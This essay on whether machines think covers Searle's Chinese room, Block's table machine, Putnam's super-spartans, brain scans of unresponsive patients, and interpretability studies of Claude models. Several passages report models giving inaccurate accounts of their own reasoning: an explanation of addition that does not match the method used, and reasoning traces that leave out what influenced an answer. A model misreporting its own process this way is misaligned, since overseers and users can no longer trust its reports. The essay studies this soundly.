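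The robot reply is that the symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. Engineers could put the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for "hamburger" appeared when a hamburger was in view and led the robot to pick it up. Searle says that anyone who makes this reply concedes part of his case, namely that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it.

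Searle's answer to the robot reply works only if the understanding would have to be his own. A symbol's connection with hamburgers might give it a meaning for the robot even if Searle, as one part of the robot, knew nothing about it. Similarly, a person can know what a hamburger is even though no single cell in their brain does. The robot reply therefore depends on the systems reply, though it adds a plausible account of where the meaning comes from.

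Searle's third group of critics appealed to the problem of other minds. They argued that what people say and do is our only evidence that they understand Chinese, so anyone who accepts this evidence from people should accept it from computers. *The Turing Test (draft)* illustrates the point with a pen pal who exchanges emails with people for a lifetime and never gives anyone reason to doubt that he is a person with a mind. If he turned out to be a machine, the argument goes, it would be arbitrary to conclude that he had never had a mind, since people have no other evidence of one another's minds.

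Searle replies that he is asking what understanding is, while the problem of other minds is about how people find out who has it. He assumes that people have minds, as a physicist assumes that there are physical objects. He denies that understanding could consist simply of running a program with the right inputs and outputs, since the man in the room does this without understanding.

The distinction is a good one, but we still need evidence. If we discovered that a friend had a silicon brain, we would have to decide whether that outweighed a lifetime of conversations. Similar bodies and brains also count as evidence, as Hyslop argues, so the claim that we have nothing else to go by is too strong. Searle can use this evidence for people, but he can't use it to determine which unfamiliar systems understand. He does allow that Martians might have minds with brains made of different stuff.

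### Storms, milk and proofs

Searle also argues, independently of the Chinese room, that there is no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. He thinks the brain produces thought through its particular causal powers, much as a cow's body produces milk, and that a program can describe the process without having those powers.

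Dennett's contrast between simulated milk and simulated proofs shows why the storm example does not settle the matter. Milk has to have a certain chemical composition, which a computer's description of it lacks, but a proof needs only the right logical structure, which it keeps when someone copies it from a blackboard to a screen. A perfect simulation of some activities, including adding numbers and playing chess by post, seems to be no different from the real thing.

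Searle can reply that a proof on a screen is a proof only to someone who understands it, and that a calculator adds only in the sense that people treat its lights as numbers. Dennett's example is also about a product, and a correct proof is correct whatever produced it, so it cannot by itself show that its producer was thinking. To answer Searle, a defender of thinking machines would have to show that a simulation of thinking reproduces the process itself and not just its results.

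Functionalists believe that it is, since a detailed enough simulation of a mental state's causal role would include a state that really played that role. Someone who thinks that thought depends on brain chemistry will expect thought to be more like milk. The comparison with a storm therefore states Searle's view vividly, but it gives functionalists no independent reason to accept it.

### Different conclusions

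Block and Searle each argue that their imagined machine converses without thinking, but they draw different conclusions. Block's objection is to a machine that does almost nothing except look up stored replies. He allows that a different program might think, and he expects that an intelligent machine would have general methods for learning and solving problems. Searle denies that any program could be enough for thought, whether the rules in the room describe a table, a method of reasoning or the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain.

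At the end of his paper, Block comes close to Searle's position. He imagines a robot that works out what a particular person would say by applying a complete theory of that person's psychology, and doubts that it would be thinking. To strengthen the intuition, he replaces its computer with a tiny man who knows only Chinese and uses a Chinese manual of the person's psychology to work out which sounds the person would make. But he adds in a note that some machines would be intelligent even if people inside them manipulated the symbols. He thinks this depends on whether the causal relations among the machine's states mirror those among a person's mental states. Shieber reports that Block later said his doubts about such simulations went too far.

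The two arguments also have different implications for looking inside a machine. If Block is right, examining the program could be decisive, since it might reveal a lookup table. If Searle is right, no discovery about the program could show that a computer understands, and investigators would have to find out whether its hardware had the same causal powers as a brain.

Block's and Searle's arguments also differ in how they affect the value of conversation as evidence. Shieber's limits on storage don't answer Searle's argument, because a computer might need only an ordinary amount of memory to run the Chinese room's program. Searle's conclusion allows that some computer's hardware might have the right causal powers. But the same program would produce the same conversation on hardware that lacked them, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Someone who treats a computer's conversation as evidence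 that it thinks can therefore accept Block's argument but has to reject Searle's.

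## Looking inside: unresponsive patients and language models

Block and Searle could state what went on inside their imagined machines. Anyone who studies a real brain or computer has to find out what is going on inside it and then work out which parts of that activity are thinking. Neuroscientists have done something like this with patients who cannot move or speak. Researchers who study language models can record far more of the inner workings, but they have no standard for comparison because there are no machines that everyone agrees can think.

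### Patients who follow instructions without moving

After a severe brain injury, a person may open their eyes but show no sign of understanding anything. Doctors call this a vegetative state. They have traditionally diagnosed it at the bedside, partly by asking the patient to do things such as move a hand. This method can miss a patient who understands the request but cannot carry it out.

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they placed her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and told her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her apartment. The two tasks increased blood flow in different regions, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

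Neurologists now call this cognitive motor dissociation, meaning that a patient's brain responds to instructions although their body does not. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports how common it was among 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside using a standard scale. Within a week of this examination, they recorded the patient's brain activity with fMRI, EEG (which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp), or both, while giving instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". The bedside examiners did not know the results of the recordings, and the researchers used largely automatic procedures to determine whether a recording contained a response.

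| Bedside finding | Patients | Response on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in a brain recording. But the recordings showed no response in most of the patients who did visibly follow commands. One likely reason is that the imagery tasks are harder than the bedside ones, because the patient has to remember an instruction and concentrate on it for minutes.

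A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose, for illustration, that the test detects 38% of patients who can follow commands and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of those who cannot. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a patient can follow commands by about 8 (38/5), while a negative result lowers those odds by only about a third (62/95 is about 0.65). At that false positive rate, 241 patients who all lacked the ability would produce about 12 positive results, far fewer than 60.

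Inferring from blood flow that a patient is imagining tennis depends on earlier tests with people who can talk. Each centre first tried its methods on between 5 and 16 healthy volunteers, and between 70% and 100% of them produced the expected response. Volunteers can say whether they were doing the task, so researchers can learn which pattern of activity goes with it. They then look for that pattern in patients, who have the same kind of brain. Hyslop's argument about other minds, from like causes to like effects, is similar.

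How long the response lasts also matters. The word "tennis" might set off a brief automatic reaction in someone who understood nothing, but that reaction would probably not last throughout the task. Some patients' brains process speech but show no sign that the patient is following instructions, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts these patients in a separate category.

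The method still has serious problems. The share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, perhaps because the centres used different tasks and recruited different patients. When patients had both fMRI and EEG, the two tests agreed little more often than they would by chance, so researchers cannot use either test to confirm the other. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because patients' awareness fluctuates or because the tests measure different abilities.

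These patients are nevertheless good evidence that someone can think without any visible behaviour. A behaviourist might reply that they do respond to commands, with their brains instead of their hands. The reply has some merit, since the test is like a conversation: one person gives an instruction and looks for a suitable response. But behaviourists do not usually count a change in blood flow as behaviour, and nobody could have interpreted it without studying brains first.

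### Super-spartans

Unlike Bodien's patients, who cannot show what they are thinking, the people Putnam (1965) imagines in *Brains and Behavior* choose not to show what they feel. His "super-spartans" have trained themselves never to wince, scream or clench their fists, however much pain they are in. If they mention the pain at all, they do so in pleasant, steady voices. He also describes "super-super-spartans", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word.

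Putnam objects to behaviourism by imagining super-super-spartans, who feel pain but never show it. A behaviourist may reply that the story is untestable, because nobody could distinguish a super-super-spartan from someone who had never felt pain. Putnam agrees that behaviour alone would not distinguish them, but answers that investigators could examine their brains.

Putnam considers two ways of doing this. In the first, scientists know that a certain electrical spike occurs in ordinary people's brains whenever they are in pain, and they find the same spike in a super-super-spartan. He thinks this is too simple, because the scientists have checked the connection only in ordinary people, and a spike could have almost any cause.

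In the second, scientists discover a new kind of brain wave and a simple way to decode it into English. When they try it on ordinary people, the decoded words match what those people are thinking. The same method then turns a super-super-spartan's waves into coherent sentences about unbearable pain. This is much better evidence, because a random process would not produce coherent English. Putnam compares it to the discovery of cadmium in the sun. Nobody has heated cadmium there to check that it gives off the same light as on Earth, but the conclusion fits so well with the rest of physics that we have no other likely explanation.

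Putnam thinks such evidence is fallible. He imagines that scientists later find a second kind of wave in the super-super-spartans, which decodes as laughter at the Earthlings who believed the first kind. The scientists would then have to reconsider. They have to rule out the reasonable alternative explanations, though not every conceivable one.

The tennis test resembles both of Putnam's cases. Like the spike, it relies on a pattern that researchers first found in other people, but patients are much more like healthy volunteers than super-super-spartans may be. The pattern also changes appropriately with the instruction, which an isolated spike would not do. A language model has no brain, so researchers cannot look for the patterns they found in volunteers. They have to look for evidence more like the decoded waves, in the form of internal states that make sense as steps towards an answer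 and are hard to explain in any other way.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Engineers can read every number inside a language model while it works, but the numbers are difficult to interpret. A network's individual units, its artificial neurons, usually take part in several unrelated calculations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a way around this problem, which they used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic:

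1. They trained a more readable network to imitate much of the model's internal activity. Its 30 million units, called features, often stand for something recognisable, such as a word, a place or a type of sum.
2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that made them active.
3. They traced which features influenced one another on the way to a particular answer.
4. They suppressed or activated some of those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as they expected.

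The researchers found that the model used two main paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, treating it as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrived at a number near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

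The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found that the model used the same two paths as before to produce its answer in this conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying the 1. Its explanation therefore displays schoolbook addition, although the model didn't add that way. The missing carry in Turing's specimen dialogue also suggests schoolbook addition, whether or not the respondent used it.

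This does not show that the model wasn't thinking, because people also give false accounts of how they reach their decisions. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs. Some of them later explain why they preferred the one they had rejected, but nobody concludes from this that they never think. In both cases, the explanation can be poor evidence of the process behind the answer.

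The two paths show that the model had not simply memorised the answer to "36 + 59", though they do not show that it was thinking either, since a pocket calculator can add. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model read tables of astronomical measurements and lists of journal articles. In one case, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*, which was 1995 because the journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. The model has a small lookup table for adding single digits, as many people do, but it uses this table as one step in many different tasks, whereas Block's machine has to store a separate reply for every conversation.

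### Planned rhymes and unspoken steps

Other findings from the same research give more support to the idea that the model plans and reasons. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

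These features also affected the words that came before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line as well as the end, so that the line led naturally to a different word. In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. It is reasonable to call this planning in a limited sense, since the model represents a later word and chooses earlier words that lead up to it. These results don't show whether the model has longer-term plans.

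Another example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers found features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link would not include a separate Texas step to replace. The researchers also found signs of a direct link, so the model seems to have used both methods.

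Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Their readable network copies the original imperfectly, and it does not explain why the model pays attention to some earlier tokens rather than others. Some experiments also required them to activate features far more strongly than the model normally does, and in one the answer changed only at about four times the normal strength. Such a change is better evidence of what a feature can do than of what it did in the original calculation.

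### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces another way to look for unspoken steps in newer Claude models. Each layer of a model updates its list of numbers for the current token. The researchers wanted to know which words the lists in earlier layers made the model more likely to use, immediately or later.

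They estimated how much a small change to the list at a given layer would change the final lists at that position and later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave them a matrix, or grid of numbers, for each layer. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the calculation is:

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers at that layer, *J* is the average effect on the final list, and *W* turns a final list into a score for each word. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such effects. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to use at some point, although it may never write them.

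When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the part of the list that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that each needed an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as expected 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

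The part for "spider" might already have contained some trace of the number 8, so that replacing it changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared the effects of replacing the intermediate word and replacing the answer at different layers. Replacing the intermediate word worked at earlier layers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in the order in which they are calculated.

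In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens, but the model wrote only about the painting. Someone reading only the text could not have told that the model was doing arithmetic, so this case is the reverse of a face that frowns with nothing happening behind it.

The lens closely resembles Putnam's method of decoding brain waves, but it has a weakness that his method lacks. It scores words for any numbers it is given, so a readable word is weak evidence by itself. A passage about webs might bring "spider" to the top through association, without the model using it to answer the question. The experiments in which researchers replace one word with another are therefore much better evidence than the words alone.

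An experiment with a Spanish passage shows why this distinction matters. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or just continue the passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Although the word was present in all three tasks, the model relied on it only for the first two.

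The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest words in the lens at each position, except those the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. But in the strongest version of the experiment, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. One would expect this result if the model used these unspoken words for flexible reasoning and handled routine tasks in another way.

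Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to a global workspace, a theory of how the brain makes a small part of its information available for speech, reasoning and action. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark in their commentary, though their enthusiasm deserves some caution because the finding supports their own theory. They also note that the model lacks a body, lasting memory of events, and the continuous feedback loops found in brains. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues consider the finding the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have conscious experiences. The experiments bear more directly on thinking than on consciousness, because they test whether a model can use a piece of information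 for different purposes.

Suppressing the words in the lens also changed what the models wrote about themselves. When they were asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, their writing became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when they described the feelings of a person opening an unexpected letter. These internal words seem to help a model write about experience in general, so the change is poor evidence that the model has experiences of its own.

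The Jacobian lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. The patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. In an experiment with sixteen kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, replacing words changed the answer as expected in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Most of the research comes from the company that makes Claude, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings in a different model for his commentary.

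### Reasoning traces

Claude gave its account of adding 36 and 59 after it had answered. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it might be a better guide to how a model reached that answer. But we still need to know what produced the on-screen text labeled "thinking", just as we need to know what produced a furrowed brow.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop calling these texts "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces", because the names imply that the text resembles the steps a person might take and that users can read it as a window into the model's thinking. They call this a dangerous form of anthropomorphism that confuses people about how the models work and how to use them, and leads to questionable research. Producing such text has become a standard way to improve models' performance on reasoning tasks, and they do not deny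 that it helps.

The text can help the model answer without describing what the model is doing. Unlike the cartoon's brow, which has no effect on the computer's work, the trace is part of the process as well as a display, because the model uses each token as input when it generates the next. But the text can influence an answer in ways that its ordinary meaning does not reveal. For example, "let me check that" might lead the model towards the kind of careful answers that often followed the phrase in its training text, even if no checking took place.

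Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence that the content of the written steps matters. They suppressed the words in the Jacobian lens while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer straight away. They attribute this difference to the model being able to store intermediate results on the page when it could no longer hold them internally. People do much the same when a sum is too long to do in their heads. This supports treating some traces as the model's working, at least in mathematics, where each line contains a result that the next line needs.

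A language model's reasoning trace may not include everything that affected its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a known influence. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question comes with a note that a professor favours C. If the switch happens reliably, the note influenced the answer, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions it. A trace that gives only other reasons for C would look like independent reasoning, even though the note caused the switch. One measure of faithfulness is the proportion of such cases in which the trace mentions the note.

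This test can expose an omission, but it cannot show whether the steps in the trace affected the answer. For that, researchers would need to change a step and see whether the answer changed. A trace might do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might mention the professor's note but include pages of calculation that made no difference, or leave out the note but include a calculation that the model used.

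Lindsey and colleagues conclude that models' written reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside them, and warn that it may not be safe to rely on it for medical advice. Written reasoning is therefore stronger evidence of thought when its steps are necessary for the answer and someone has checked them. The reflective phrases around the steps are much weaker evidence, because a model could have learned them from human writing.

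### The calibration problem

All this evidence from inside brains and machines depends on behaviour at some point. Researchers know what imagined tennis looks like in a scanner because volunteers who can speak have imagined it while being scanned. Researchers label a model's features by looking at the texts that activate them. Lindsey and colleagues say that the best check on their experiments is whether the model's output changes. A critic may ask how internal evidence could be more reliable than behaviour if researchers need behaviour to interpret it.

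Putnam's discussion of polio provides an answer, because it shows how evidence gathered from outward signs can later correct judgments based on those signs. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms and found the virus by studying people who had them, so their knowledge of the virus depended on the symptoms. Yet they later concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio, because they did not have the virus. Putnam thinks that the word "polio" had always meant the disease that normally causes the symptoms, and that doctors had discovered more about it. Similarly, a scan can lead doctors to revise their view of an unresponsive patient.

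The comparison works less well for machines. Doctors had good reason to think that most people with the symptoms of polio had the same disease. Neuroscientists can likewise assume that healthy volunteers think, and use them as a standard for patients. Nobody can assume that a group of language models thinks without already having answered the question at issue, which is whether they do.

Philosophers and scientists also disagree about which processes amount to thinking. Block says his table machine lacks richness, but cannot say exactly what richness is. Gurnee and colleagues took their list of properties from a theory about human brains. A system with those properties resembles people in some important ways, but a machine might think without them, just as Block's Martians were intelligent despite having minds quite different from ours. Searle would reject any list that a program could satisfy.

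Without an agreed list, it is also hard to know what to conclude from the addition case. The model's method differs from the one children learn, but people who are good at mental arithmetic often do something similar: they estimate the size of an answer and work out its last digit separately. That the method is unfamiliar, or that researchers can describe it step by step, is not a reason to deny that it is thinking.

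Even without an agreed list, looking inside can rule out some explanations. Investigators can recognise a clock that moves a cartoon's brow, or a table that stores every reply, without a theory of thought. They only need to know what such a mechanism would look like and how it would respond to interference. A machine that stored "Austin" as its reply to the question about Dallas would not switch to "Sacramento" if someone replaced Texas with California halfway through the calculation.

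Ruling out an unthinking mechanism can raise the probability that a machine thinks, even if no process in it has been identified as thinking. Suppose an observer assigns a 10% chance that a machine thinks, a 50% chance that it only retrieves stored replies, and a 40% chance that it works in some other unthinking way. If an inspection rules out stored replies without favouring either remaining view, the chance that the machine thinks rises to 20% (10 of the remaining 50 percentage points).

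The other unthinking mechanisms now account for the remaining 80%, and the observer may be unable to describe most of them. Inspection can rule out only mechanisms that investigators already know how to recognise.
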